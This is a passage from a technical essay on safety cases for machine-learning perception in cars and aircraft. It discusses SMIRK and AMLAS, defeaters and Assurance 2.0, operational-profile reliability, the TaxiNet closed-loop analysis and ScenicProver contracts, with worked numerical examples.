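The team then tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations, and 13 with geometric shapes. They repeated all 38 with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and it braked for every pedestrian, including the construction worker, who appeared in only eight tests. Two of the 25 original pedestrian encounters ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting the pedestrian. The test still counted as a pass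 because the requirement was only to start braking. Getting from such results to a claim about the whole car is a separate problem.

### What the SMIRK case leaves open

Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They did not systematically study how the assurance case would transfer to one, and they expect data management and deployment to change most. Only scripted objects appear in their simulator, so the model is never exposed to the variety of bushes, signposts and animals beside a real road. All the pedestrians have the same radar signature, which may have affected the system tests. Some of the team had earlier found that similar scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators. The case also excludes deliberate attacks and interactions with other driver assistance systems.

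The project removed most of the records of which partner had contributed what, because the industrial partners worried about liability. The team accepted that this weakened their work. A carmaker could not remove such records, because a reviewer needs to know who ran a test and whether that person was independent.

Since then, others have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, and members of the York group have applied it to wildfire alerts. Paterson and colleagues also report on a system for diagnosing prostate cancer. During its deployment, it emerged that the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the tissue. This was a new hazard, so the team had to go back to the hazard analysis on which the first stage depends. The 2025 version of AMLAS therefore puts more weight on assurance after release, including monitors in operation. ISO/PAS 8800,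 which Borg and colleagues listed as a future standard, now exists. But the York group still describe larger real-world deployments as future work.

### A car that takes instructions

SMIRK's detector performs a narrow image-analysis task. SimLingo, a newer research system, drives a simulated car with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and written instructions and produces driving actions and explanations in words. A passenger might tell such a car to reverse while a child is standing behind it. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes one argument pattern to support the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another to support the claim that it accepts safe ones.

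Yu and colleagues' hazard analysis covers nine manoeuvres, such as overtaking, turning at an intersection and reversing. A conventional analysis identifies what could go wrong in each. Yu and colleagues also record "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction. This addition is sensible because a car that refused every instruction would pass any test of rejecting dangerous ones. However, they want SimLingo to accept safe instructions partly because it would otherwise collect too many penalty points in the simulator. On a real road, the reason would have to be a hazard, such as a car refusing to stop when a passenger is ill.

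The patterns organise an argument and do not replace the analyses beneath it. AMLAS cannot simply fill the gap, since Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for supervised learning and exclude large language models from their main concern. Still, much of its structure carries over:

- **Scoping** works in the same way, but the passenger's words become part of the operating environment.
- **Safety requirements** need new evidence. Whether "overtake now" is dangerous depends on the traffic, so someone has to define the correct response for each combination of instruction and scene. The requirements should limit both dangerous instructions obeyed and safe ones refused.
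- **Data management** can keep its four properties, but completeness becomes much harder. Engineers can list levels of rain, whereas passengers can phrase the same request in countless ways.
- **Model learning** still needs a development log. If the developers start from a language model that another company trained, they may be unable to document its training data.
- **Verification** still needs independent testers and unseen data, now with unseen wordings as well as unseen roads.
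- **Deployment** carries over most directly. The testers still have to check the exact model on the car's own hardware, with the actions feeding back into what the camera sees next.

Yu and colleagues leave the study of ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions to future work. Such instructions matter a great deal because a passenger who has just been refused will probably rephrase the request.

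In this procedure, authors write the lowest claims first and then search the system's documents for suitable evidence. This is convenient, but it makes it easy to pick only the results that support those claims. Authors should also have to list any results that count against them.

### Complete paperwork and convincing arguments

A team can finish all six stages of AMLAS and still have no good reason to believe that its component is safe. Adler and Klaes made a similar complaint about the SIL tables. SMIRK has all 34 documents that its version of AMLAS requires, yet the boxes that present its final arguments consist mostly of document titles. The box for the data argument, for example, lists nine documents without explaining why they are enough. The surrounding text explains how the claims fit together, but not why missing 7% of pedestrians would be acceptable.

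Hawkins and colleagues want each AMLAS pattern to show how far the evidence supports the claim, and to make the assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties explicit. The York group did not intend AMLAS as a checklist, and several patterns have a space for a written justification, such as one for how the team turned a safety requirement into a metric. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

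They also reply that safety is a property of the whole system. They see AMLAS's strength as linking each model requirement to a system hazard. They think a team should combine it with guidance that covers the rest of the system and its surroundings. Some members of the group have since published a "BIG argument" for AI safety cases, which Yu and colleagues list alongside AMLAS among recent assurance methods.

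This reply is right about the method's purpose, but it doesn't show that the method works. SMIRK's developers combined AMLAS with ISO 21448, a system-level standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, and still ended up with a requirement that did not distinguish unfamiliar people from objects. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well AMLAS produces a clear safety case, and they list how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify the data properties as open questions.

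The documents are still worth having. Borg and colleagues published their counts for each group of pedestrians, with and without the out-of-distribution check, so a reader can find the problem with the construction worker by subtraction. A reader could not have found it from the overall miss rate of 3.2% alone.

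## From an analysis result to a safety claim

A safety case makes claims about pedestrians the car has not yet encountered, and someone has to infer those claims from test results. The inference can fail even when every evidence packet is free of errors.

Suppose the carmaker adds a simulation to its evidence for the braking car. Engineers run camera model 4.2 through 2,000 simulated street scenes, each with one pedestrian. The model detects 1,860 of them, or 93%, by the time the car is 25 metres away. These figures are invented, and the match with one of SMIRK's limits is a coincidence. The engineers can be 95% confident that the detection rate in scenes of this kind is at least 92%. They want to conclude that the model detects at least 92% of pedestrians on dry urban roads in daylight. That rate is too low to justify releasing a car, but the reasoning would be the same for 99.99%.

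*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes such a step as turning "something measured" into "something useful". Its safety case concerns the misuse of AI models for cyberattacks, but the distinction applies to any test. Here the measured claim is about simulated scenes and the useful claim is about real roads.

### Five premises

To get from the measured claim to the useful one, the engineers need five premises. Each has at least one plausible defeater.

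| Premise | A defeater for the 93% result | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement was sound. | The scoring script accepts any box that touches the pedestrian, so a box around a nearby lamp post counts as a detection. | Score the saved outputs again with a stricter script. |
| It concerned this system. | The simulation used a confidence threshold of 0.30. The car uses 0.40 and will detect fewer people. | Repeat the simulation at 0.40. |
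| The tested conditions represent the intended ones. | The simulator does not render glare, but the car will drive towards low sun. | Add glare and check it against recordings, or exclude low sun from the claim. |
| The measured quantity stands for the safety property. | The model can detect a pedestrian at 25 metres but report a distance of 35. | Measure the distance error too, with a limit based on the braking distance. |
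| No known defeater remains. | PD-017, the test on recorded video, lists six missed children in low sun, and nobody has investigated them. | Find the cause and test the correction. |

An engineer with access to the records can probably check the first two premises in a day. The third and fourth are harder to check because they concern the road and the brakes, so even a careful simulation cannot establish them.

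One reason to doubt the third premise is that the same model missed 0.30% of pedestrians at 25 metres in PD-017 but 7% in the simulation, more than twenty times the rate. The simulator may be harder than the road on average, as the engineers could argue, which would make the useful claim conservative. But it could be too hard in the shade, perhaps because its pedestrians look artificial, and too easy in low sun because it has no glare. The overall miss rate would then be a poor guide to the conditions in which the car is most likely to hit someone.

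To test the fourth premise, suppose that the controller starts to brake when the reported distance falls to 25 metres, and that the model overestimates distances by 10 metres. The car then starts braking 15 metres from the pedestrian but needs 19 metres to stop, even though the detection rate is still 93%. NCC Group's *goal based regulation* uses the example of self-driving cars to warn that "safe enough" can come to mean only whatever is easiest to measure.

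If the first four premises are true, the useful claim follows without the fifth, apart from sampling error. The fifth is needed because nobody can be certain of the first four. It records that people have looked for defeaters, meaning reasons to reject those premises, and dealt with what they found. It supports the claim only as far as the search was thorough, since a team that never looked would also have no known defeaters.

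### Warrants and defeaters in use

The third and fourth premises belong to the warrant, the reason the step holds. Authors can write a warrant as a side claim next to the step it supports and give it its own evidence. In an example from Barrett and colleagues, a developer has successfully tested a procedure for shutting down a dangerous AI system. The side claim is that the test resembled real conditions. The defeater is evidence that staff will not follow the procedure under pressure.

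Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a month of road recordings in which the model missed 15% of pedestrians. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the faulty scoring script. An undercutting defeater, such as the missing glare, is a reason to think the claim doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

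The type determines which replies can work. Correcting the script fixes the measurement. Increasing the number of scenes from two thousand to two million does not address the glare if none of the scenes include it.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found that engineers tend to document defeaters poorly and inconsistently. One of their examples is a drone whose safety case claims that it can fly safely in current wind conditions, which is doubtful if there is unexpected turbulence higher up. From 46 papers they derived 16 criteria for documenting such doubts and turned them into a standard card. A card for the missing glare would record:

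- who raised the doubt, how, and for which version of the model
- the conditions in which it applies and why it matters
- the proposed remedy, its limits and the risk that remains
- what should cause the team to look at it again.

Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies of their own and leave user studies to future work, so it is unclear how much the cards would help a carmaker.

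*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a proposal by Goodenough and colleagues to count defeaters, so that a team that has resolved four of five would write 4|5. This is easy to calculate, but it gives the missing glare the same weight as a trivial doubt, and the total depends on how hard the team has looked for defeaters.

### Assurance 2.0

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) presents a stricter way to write these arguments. The writer builds the argument from the five building blocks of Claims-Arguments-Evidence and states the side conditions under which each step holds. The search for defeaters is also part of the case, much as the search for hazards is part of safety engineering.

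One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples starts from a report of random tests and a claim that the system fails on no more than a certain fraction of demands. The first draft of the argument goes from the report to the claim in a single step. In the second draft, evidence incorporation establishes only that the system passed N tests. A separate substitution step then leads to the claim about the failure rate, with a side claim that the statistical model is valid and correctly applied. Stating the lower claim separately makes its weakness easier to see, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore replace it with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures".

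The measured claim from the simulation also has to include the number of scenes, 2,000, because "the model detected 1,860 pedestrians" would be true even of a model that had missed 10,000 others.

Decomposition steps also have a side condition, that the subclaims together cover everything that matters. In the braking example, the claim that the car stops in time rests on three subclaims, one of which is that the controller and brakes reach full braking within half a second. Suppose that half second begins when the controller receives the model's report, and the report takes 0.45 seconds to arrive. All three subclaims are still true, but the car travels more than 6 metres before the report arrives, which uses up its margin. The missing side condition is that there is no further delay between the stages.

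Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure they discuss, by Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if the claim is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The measure is positive for strong evidence, close to zero for weak evidence and negative for counterevidence. Suppose an engineer thinks that a result as good as 93% has a probability of 0.8 if the useful claim is true and 0.6 if glare makes it false. The measure is then 0.2 divided by 1.4, or about 0.14. With realistic glare in the simulator, the second probability might fall to 0.1, and the measure would rise to about 0.78. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using numbers and accept "low", "medium" and "high" instead. Even an informal estimate makes the engineer ask whether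 the simulation would have given the same result if the claim were false.

A case meets Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, which they call indefeasibility, when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some doubts may remain if somebody has examined them and consciously accepted them. Their later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), assesses a case from four perspectives: its logic, its probability, its response to challenges and its residual risks.

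### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in an assurance case is deductive if its subclaims guarantee the claim above them, and inductive if they support that claim but could all be true while it is false. Assurance cases typically use inductive steps, according to *CoDefeater* (2024). Bloomfield and Rushby want every step above the evidence to be deductive unless that is impossible. They exempt the lowest step, in which a person judges whether the evidence is weighty enough to accept the measured claim.

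An inductive version of the simulation argument might be: "The model detected 93% of pedestrians in the simulator, and simulators are usually a fair guide, so it probably detects about as many on the road." To make the step deductive, the author has to add a premise, such as "The detection rate on roads in the operational design domain is no lower than in the simulator." A reviewer can dispute this premise and an engineer can test it, whereas "a fair guide" is too vague for either.

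This is the main reason to use deductive steps, which Bloomfield and Rushby say ensure that "doubts have nowhere to hide". If nobody knows yet what the missing premise is, the author can insert an unsupported side claim labelled "something missing here" to keep the gap visible while work continues.

The reason to use inductive steps is that they reflect the available knowledge more accurately. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover what an AI system can do after training it and often judge it by comparison with an existing system. Both practices lead safety arguments to rely more on induction and statistics. Lee and colleagues focus mainly on generative AI, but engineers did not write the camera model's behaviour line by line either. They may also be unable to justify the added premise about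 the simulator. In that case, the deductive step is valid, but the argument is no stronger than before.

Bloomfield and Rushby run into this difficulty themselves. One of their examples uses probabilities estimated by experts and lists two sources of doubt about the estimates. That step of the argument is deductive only if the list is complete. They are not sure that it is, so they add a third entry, "other doubts", and call the step inductive. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they also consider it currently infeasible to understand machine learning as thoroughly as high assurance requires. They recommend trusting learned components as little as possible and guarding them with simpler systems, but concede that a guard for a self-driving car may need machine learning to see the road.

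Barrett and colleagues also warn that a deductive argument may look valid while a key term changes its meaning. In the measured claim, "detects" means that the model drew a box with a confidence above the threshold set for the simulation. If "detects" in the useful claim means that the car registers the pedestrian in time to stop, the inference from the measured claim to the useful one fails.

The two views differ less than they seem to, because neither side thinks that logic alone can show that a simulator result holds on the road. Barrett and colleagues accept deductive and inductive steps in one argument, as long as the deductive steps are valid and the inductive steps meet a credibility threshold set beforehand. For a learned component, it seems best to write the steps deductively, so that the premises are visible, and then to judge premises such as the one about the simulator as inductive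 generalisations.

### Evidence from another deployment

The second and third premises both depend on whether evidence about one thing counts as evidence about another. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a strict rule for this. Huang wrote it for language-model agents, but it also makes sense for physical systems.

Huang defines a deployment as the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and environment. Changing any of these can change the behaviour, so evidence from one deployment supports a claim about another only if a separate argument shows that it transfers. A result on a named set of tests likewise supports a claim only about that set until somebody shows that it generalises to risk in use.

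For the braking car, a deployment would include the model, the threshold, the camera, the car's computer, the controller and the roads. The simulation used an artificial camera and artificial roads, so its scope does not match the deployment's. Under the rule, the 93% supports a claim about the simulator but does not establish the claim about real roads.

To build a transfer argument, the engineers could recreate the 4,000 recorded encounters of PD-017 in the simulator and check whether the model misses the same 12 pedestrians. Similar overall miss rates would not be enough, because the model could miss more pedestrians in the shade and fewer in low sun than it did in the recordings. Since 12 misses are very few, the engineers would probably have to record more difficult encounters.

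Taken literally, the rule makes every software update a new deployment, which has no evidence until somebody argues that the old tests still apply. That demand is reasonable after retraining, but if the update affects only the car's radio, a sentence or two about why the radio cannot influence the brakes should suffice. The rule shows that a transfer argument is needed but sets no standard for a good one, so engineers have to judge whether theirs is adequate.

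### Measuring overclaims

Overclaiming means accepting evidence as sufficient when something necessary is missing. The benchmark *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, June 2026) measures how often simple acceptance rules overclaim. It tests records of decisions by software agents and includes no physical systems.

The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases. Each contains the records of one decision by an agent and a question about it, such as who authorised the action or which policy applied. The records come from eight kinds of record-keeping system. The records are complete in eight cases, and in the other 56 a program has damaged them in one of seven ways, for example by removing the policy or by making the records inconsistent about who acted. Since the program determines what is missing, fixed rules give the correct verdicts without human judges.

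Solozobov defines the overclaim rate as the number of cases that a rule wrongly accepts divided by the number of cases on which it gives a verdict.

| Rule for accepting the records | Accepted | Wrongly accepted | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trace of the decision exists | 56 of 64 | 48 | 75% |
| The records follow a valid schema | 56 of 64 | 48 | 75% |
| A ledger entry exists | 40 of 64 | 32 | 50% |
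| All four documents on a checklist exist | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0% |
| The validator for that kind of record passes | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0% |
| A detailed scorer checks eight properties | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0% |

The eight complete cases make the first two rules look slightly better than they are. Each of these rules accepted 48 of the 56 damaged cases, or 86%.

A rule that rejected everything would also have an overclaim rate of zero, so Solozobov separately counts the complete cases that each rule wrongly rejects. None of the six rules wrongly rejected a complete case. The checklist and the validators therefore reached the correct verdict in every case, as did the detailed scorer. The detailed scorer, which is based on Solozobov's earlier method, also has to classify each property, and only 56% of its classifications were correct. The benchmark shows that the mere existence of a trace or ledger is a poor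 reason to accept the evidence, but it gives little support to the claim that reviewers need a detailed scorer to avoid overclaiming.

Solozobov used a program to damage most of the cases, and the simplest rules are deliberately weak, so the 75% also doesn't estimate how often people overclaim in practice.

The same measure could work for safety cases. A test team could take a complete packet such as PD-017, remove the uncertainty from one copy, the exclusions from another and the version numbers from a third, and count how many copies a reviewer or a checking tool accepts. This would test whether the reviewer or tool notices missing information, but not whether either notices a bad inference, because the packet for a simulation without glare can be complete.

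## From component performance to system safety

Suppose the engineers have resolved every doubt about their test results, and the lowest claim about camera model 4.2 is true: it misses no more pedestrians at 25 metres than its share of the target allows. The top claim is about collisions, and the car's collision risk also depends on how often people step into the road and on what the controller does when detections are intermittent. The detector's share of the target also had to be derived.

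### What a requirement on the detector leaves out

The designers of the braking car intend it not to hit people, but they give the model a numerical target. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, use the term "semantic gap" for the lack of a concrete specification of which output belongs to which input. In conventional development, engineers can link each requirement to specific hardware or software. With a trained model, they have to turn the system's requirement into a measurable property of the model, which Locherer and colleagues describe as a great challenge.

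Any such number leaves something out. Under a limit of 7% missed frames, a miss at 60 metres counts the same as a miss at 20 metres. Like the frame rate in the stop-sign example, the limit also does not show whether the misses all involve one child or are spread over many pedestrians.

Locherer and colleagues suggest an indicator closer to the intention. For a system that detects people, it counts misses in consecutive frames and raises an alarm after, for example, five. They propose it as a check on the safety case during operation, but it would also make a better requirement than an average, because a run of misses is what keeps the car from braking. SMIRK's limit on repeated misses within five images was a step toward such a requirement.

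### From missed frames to failed encounters

In a new invented example, the controller looks at five successive video frames and brakes if the model has found the pedestrian in at least three of them. The model misses the pedestrian in 7% of frames. (In the simulation discussed earlier, 7% was a share of pedestrians, so the two figures are unrelated.)

The three-in-five rule protects against ghost braking. Suppose the model falsely detects a pedestrian in 1% of frames, with errors independent between frames. A controller that brakes on any single detection would then brake unnecessarily in about 5% of five-frame windows, while one that follows the three-in-five rule would do so in about 1 window in 100,000. However, the car will now fail to brake for a real person if the model misses them in three of the five frames.

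If the misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of at least three misses in five is

10 × 0.07³ × 0.93² + 5 × 0.07⁴ × 0.93 + 0.07⁵ ≈ 0.0031.

Now suppose that the model misses the same 7% of pedestrians in every frame and always detects the others. The miss rate per frame is still 7%, but the probability that an encounter fails is 0.07, more than twenty times as high as before.

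To get a rate per hour, we assume that the car has one critical encounter, in which it must brake to avoid hitting someone, per 10,000 hours of driving. The target is at most 10⁻⁶ failures per hour.

| How the 7% of misses occur | Probability that an encounter fails | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 0.0031 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% of pedestrians missed in every frame, other misses independent | 0.012 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
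| 7% of pedestrians missed in every frame, the others never | 0.07 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Always exactly three misses in an affected encounter | 0.117 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Only the top row meets the target. One persistently invisible pedestrian in a hundred is enough to push the car over the limit. A test report that gives only the per-frame miss rate does not show which row applies. The last row is the worst case for this miss rate because three misses are enough to make an encounter fail, and further misses in that encounter would not add another failure.

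Independence is also the least plausible of these patterns. At ten frames a second and 50 km/h, the car moves only 1.4 metres between frames, so the pedestrian's clothes, the light and the background hardly change. Testers can count failed encounters directly instead of assuming a pattern. In 1,000 recorded encounters, they should expect about 3 failures if the misses are independent and about 70 if they persist. The indicator from Locherer and colleagues separates the two cases even more sharply. Five misses in five frames should occur about once in 600,000 encounters if the misses are independent, but 7 times in 100 if they persist.

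The rule also takes time. Suppose the five frames begin when the pedestrian is 25 metres away. The car needs 19 metres to stop, which leaves it 6 metres, or about 0.43 seconds. At ten frames a second, the fifth frame arrives 0.4 seconds after the first, so a car that needs all five frames just manages to stop. With an equally accurate detector running at five frames a second, the fifth frame arrives after 0.8 seconds, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

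### Dividing the target among components

Dividing the target by the encounter rate gives 1%, the largest share of critical encounters in which the car may fail to brake in time. Failures of the detector, the controller and the brakes must together stay within this limit.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to divide a system's tolerable accident probability among its components. Analysts begin with a hazard study, applying guide words such as "no" or "too much" to each intended behaviour. They then arrange the possible chains of events in a fault tree, which shows how component failures combine into an accident, and adjust the component failure probabilities until the accident probability is tolerable. They must take the tolerable probability from another source, such as the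 rule in French railway law that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

The encounter rate deserves as much scrutiny as the detector. A delivery van that works all day in a crowded city centre might have ten times as many critical encounters per hour. Even with the same model and independent misses, its failure rate would then be about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which exceeds the target.

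### Reliability weighted by use

The calculation above uses one miss rate for all encounters, but a detector misses objects less often in some conditions than in others. How much its weaknesses matter depends on the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into cells and calculate the probability λ that the model misclassifies the next input:

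λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model gets an input from that cell wrong. Suppose the camera model misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary daylight and 2% in low sun (invented figures). If 5% of encounters happen in low sun, the overall miss rate λ is about 0.2%. In a northern city in winter, where the share might be 40%, λ is about 0.9%. The same model would use a fifth of the car's 1% allowance in the first case and nearly all of it in the second.

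Dong and colleagues estimate λ in four steps:

1. They measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels and choose cells smaller than that, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. They estimate each Opᵢ by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
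4. They add up the weighted results and use the variance of the total to calculate an upper confidence bound.

The main example is a set of points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The estimate of λ is 0.49%, higher than the unweighted average of 0.30% over the cells, so the errors in this example are concentrated where inputs are more common.

The error rate on the ordinary test set, however, was 1.8%, almost four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues also tried two other artificial data sets. On the one with dense training data, the test error was 0.79%, 1.5 times the estimate of 0.52%. On the one with sparse data, it was 8.0%, nearly ten times the estimate of 0.83%.

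This pattern is probably related to the empty cells, which contain no collected data. Dong and colleagues have no correct label for such a cell, so they take one from a vote among the model's own predictions. If the model is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, the method counts it as right. Sparse data leave more empty cells, which would explain why the gap is largest where data are sparse. They state their assumption that the model does better than guessing in every cell, but this assumes some of the reliability that the method is supposed to measure.

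The printed upper bounds also need checking. With an estimate of 0.004891 and a variance of 0.000004, the paper's formula gives a 97.5% bound of about 0.0088, but the results table has 0.004899. The numbers would agree if the column labelled variance contained standard deviations.

For photographs, there are far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images, estimate the profile in the compressed space and test only a sample of cells, each consisting of one image and slightly altered copies of it. This took 0.43 seconds per cell for small images of digits and 6.74 seconds for small colour photographs. The tests measure how small changes to pixels affect the model's performance, and they provide little evidence about its performance in glare unless the sampled images already contain glare.

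The method depends on knowing the profile. Dong and colleagues assume that the data set represents the profile and admit that this "may not hold in practice", since developers usually collect balanced training data, in which rare cases are overrepresented. The profile can also change after release, when the carmaker enters a new market or when drivers start to rely on the system at dusk. A cautious team could calculate λ for the worst profile it considers plausible. If it knows nothing about the share of low sun, the only safe value in the example is 2%, which exceeds the allowance.

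The formula also assumes that successive inputs are independent. For video frames, this assumption separated the top row of the earlier table from the others. The braking car's engineers could avoid this assumption by treating each encounter as one input.

### TaxiNet, where one mistake leads to another

None of these calculations accounts for how a mistake can change what the camera sees next. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) examines an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway, where a wrong turn changes every later image. The system's network, TaxiNet, is no longer new, but the analysis is simple enough to follow by hand.

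TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading from a camera image. A controller then steers straight, left or right, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next image. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the line or point more than 35 degrees away from it. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the positions into five bands and the headings into three.

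They then replace the camera and the network with a table of error probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted, for each true state, how often it reported each possible state. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for headings:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 67.5% |
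| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 95.7% |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 51.6% |

Dividing each count by its row total gives the probability of each report. If C(s, t) is the number of images with true state s and reported state t, then

α(s, t) = C(s, t) / Σᵤ C(s, u).

These probabilities and the rules for steering and movement together form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. The program PRISM calculates how likely the aircraft is to reach an unsafe state within a given number of steps.

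The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Multiplying the published probabilities gives a 27% chance that the controller wrongly steers right at the first step, usually because TaxiNet has reported a heading to the left. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. At the second step, the controller has a 3.7% chance of steering right again, which would take the aircraft past the permitted angle. The probability of both mistakes is about 1%. Two wrong turns to the left are more than a thousand times less likely, because TaxiNet almost never misreads a left heading in the dangerous direction. TaxiNet's overall accuracy for headings, 70%, does not show this difference.

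TaxiNet's mistakes also move the aircraft to positions where TaxiNet is less accurate. It reports the position correctly in 84% of images from the centre line, but only in 66% from slightly to the right and 37% from slightly to the left. Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute its good results on the line to training data in which the aircraft mostly follows the line.

They also tested a guard that rejects an image when the network's internal values match patterns associated with large errors. The guard rejected 18% of the images. Heading accuracy on the remaining images was 76%, a modest improvement. But the probability of the two wrong turns to the right on these images fell from about 1% to 0.4%, mainly because the network mistook a right heading for a left one in 4.8% of cases instead of 10.7%. A small gain in average accuracy can therefore produce a large gain in safety if it removes the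 errors that most affect safety, and the reverse is presumably also possible.

The weak point of the analysis is the assumption that TaxiNet's errors depend only on the aircraft's position and heading. The chain draws an independent error at every step, as if the weather could change completely between one image and the next. This assumption also makes the guard look very dependable. When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops retrying only after a set number of consecutive rejections (ten in the published code). If the images were independent, the probability of ten consecutive rejections would be about 3 in 100 million. In fog, however, the guard might reject all ten images because they show the same fog.

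*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate confusion matrices for TaxiNet in bright and dark scenes. For an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the published excerpt gives counts for four of the possible outputs. In bright scenes, 964 of the 1,056 outputs counted are correct, compared with only 499 of 1,147 in dark scenes, where TaxiNet outputs one wrong heading more often than the right one. Darkness usually lasts for a whole taxi run, so a single matrix for all light conditions would hide a series of related errors.

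The remedy is to analyse each scenario with its own matrix and then join the scenarios. The method searches for a condition on the aircraft's likely position at the start of a scenario. Whenever the condition holds, every scenario must fail with probability at most ε, and the condition must hold again for aircraft that complete the scenario safely. If a solver cannot confirm this, the analyst tries a larger ε. Once the solver confirms it, the probability of at least one failure in n successive scenarios is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. The method accounts for light provided someone has identified it as a factor, and tyre marks or a wet surface would need their own matrices.

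Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their images must be representative and that the distribution of inputs must not change. Because 11,108 images give only estimates of the failure probabilities, they calculated confidence intervals, but within two hours they could do so for no more than four steps. These calculations ignored errors that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 2,101 left headings were classified as "right", but that is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.14%.

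### Contracts that combine tests and proofs

TaxiNet's designers could test the network separately and calculate the rest. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to systems with many parts, some of which engineers can prove correct and others they can only test. Each part has a contract with an assumption A and a guarantee G. A simulated run satisfies the contract if G holds whenever A does.

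Every piece of evidence in ScenicProver gives a lower bound p on the probability that a contract holds, with a confidence c. The evidence can take three forms. A set of simulations gives a bound below 1. A proof checked by Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, gives p = 1. The user can also assume a value, for example from a manufacturer's data sheet.

The tool then combines the bounds. If perception works with probability at least p₁ and the brakes with probability at least p₂, both work with probability at least

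p₁ + p₂ − 1,

with confidence c₁ × c₂. This is the worst case, in which the two never fail together. The failures therefore do not have to be independent, although the pieces of evidence do.

Vin and colleagues add a rule they call "weak merge" for cases in which one contract covers the favourable conditions and another covers the rest. If the assumption A₁ of the first contract holds with probability q, the combined bound is

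p₁ × q + p₂ × (1 − q).

When engineers have proved the first contract, p₁ is 1, and they can spend all their simulation time on the rest.

#### The braking case study

The main case study is an emergency braking system that must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the median of the three readings. If two of the readings are accurate to within 10 centimetres, the median is too, whatever the third sensor reports. These are the main parts of the argument:

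| Part | Guarantee | Evidence | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Accurate to 10 cm if the car in front is at least 1.8 m wide | Assumed | 100% |
| Laser | Accurate to 10 cm without rain or snow | Assumed | 100% |
| Median filter | Returns the median reading | Proof | 100% |
| All three sensors in other conditions | Median accurate to 10 cm | Simulation | 93.34% |
| Speedometer | Exact | Assumed | 100% |
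| Safety filter | Full braking when the measured distance is too short | Proof | 100% |
| Brakes | A fixed loss of speed at each step of full braking | Assumed | 99% |

The radar and laser guarantees both apply in about 35% of the simulated scenes. After eight hours of simulation, the combined bound for perception is 95.59%. When the 99% figure for the brakes is included, the probability that the whole system keeps a sufficient following distance is at least 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, at 99.8% confidence. When Vin and colleagues tested perception in all conditions for the same eight hours, without using the sensor guarantees, the result was 91.55%.

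ScenicProver also generates the assurance case. It records which rule produced each result and prints the argument as indented text, starting with the claim about the car. Each claim has its assumptions, guarantee and evidence listed beneath it. A simulation entry identifies the scenario file by its hash and lists the numbers of successes, failures and rejected samples, so it resembles a short evidence packet. But an assumed contract has only the word "Assumed" as its evidence, so a reviewer would have to ask for the data sheet.

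The printed counts provide a check on the sensor guarantees. Both runs estimate the probability that perception is accurate across all scenes, so their raw success rates should differ only by chance. The rates were 93.9% without the guarantees and 96.4% with them, a difference of more than five standard errors. In the difficult scenes, 197 of 3,643 simulations failed. If the sensors were always accurate in the other scenes, the run that covered all scenes should have had about 130 failures, but it had 220.

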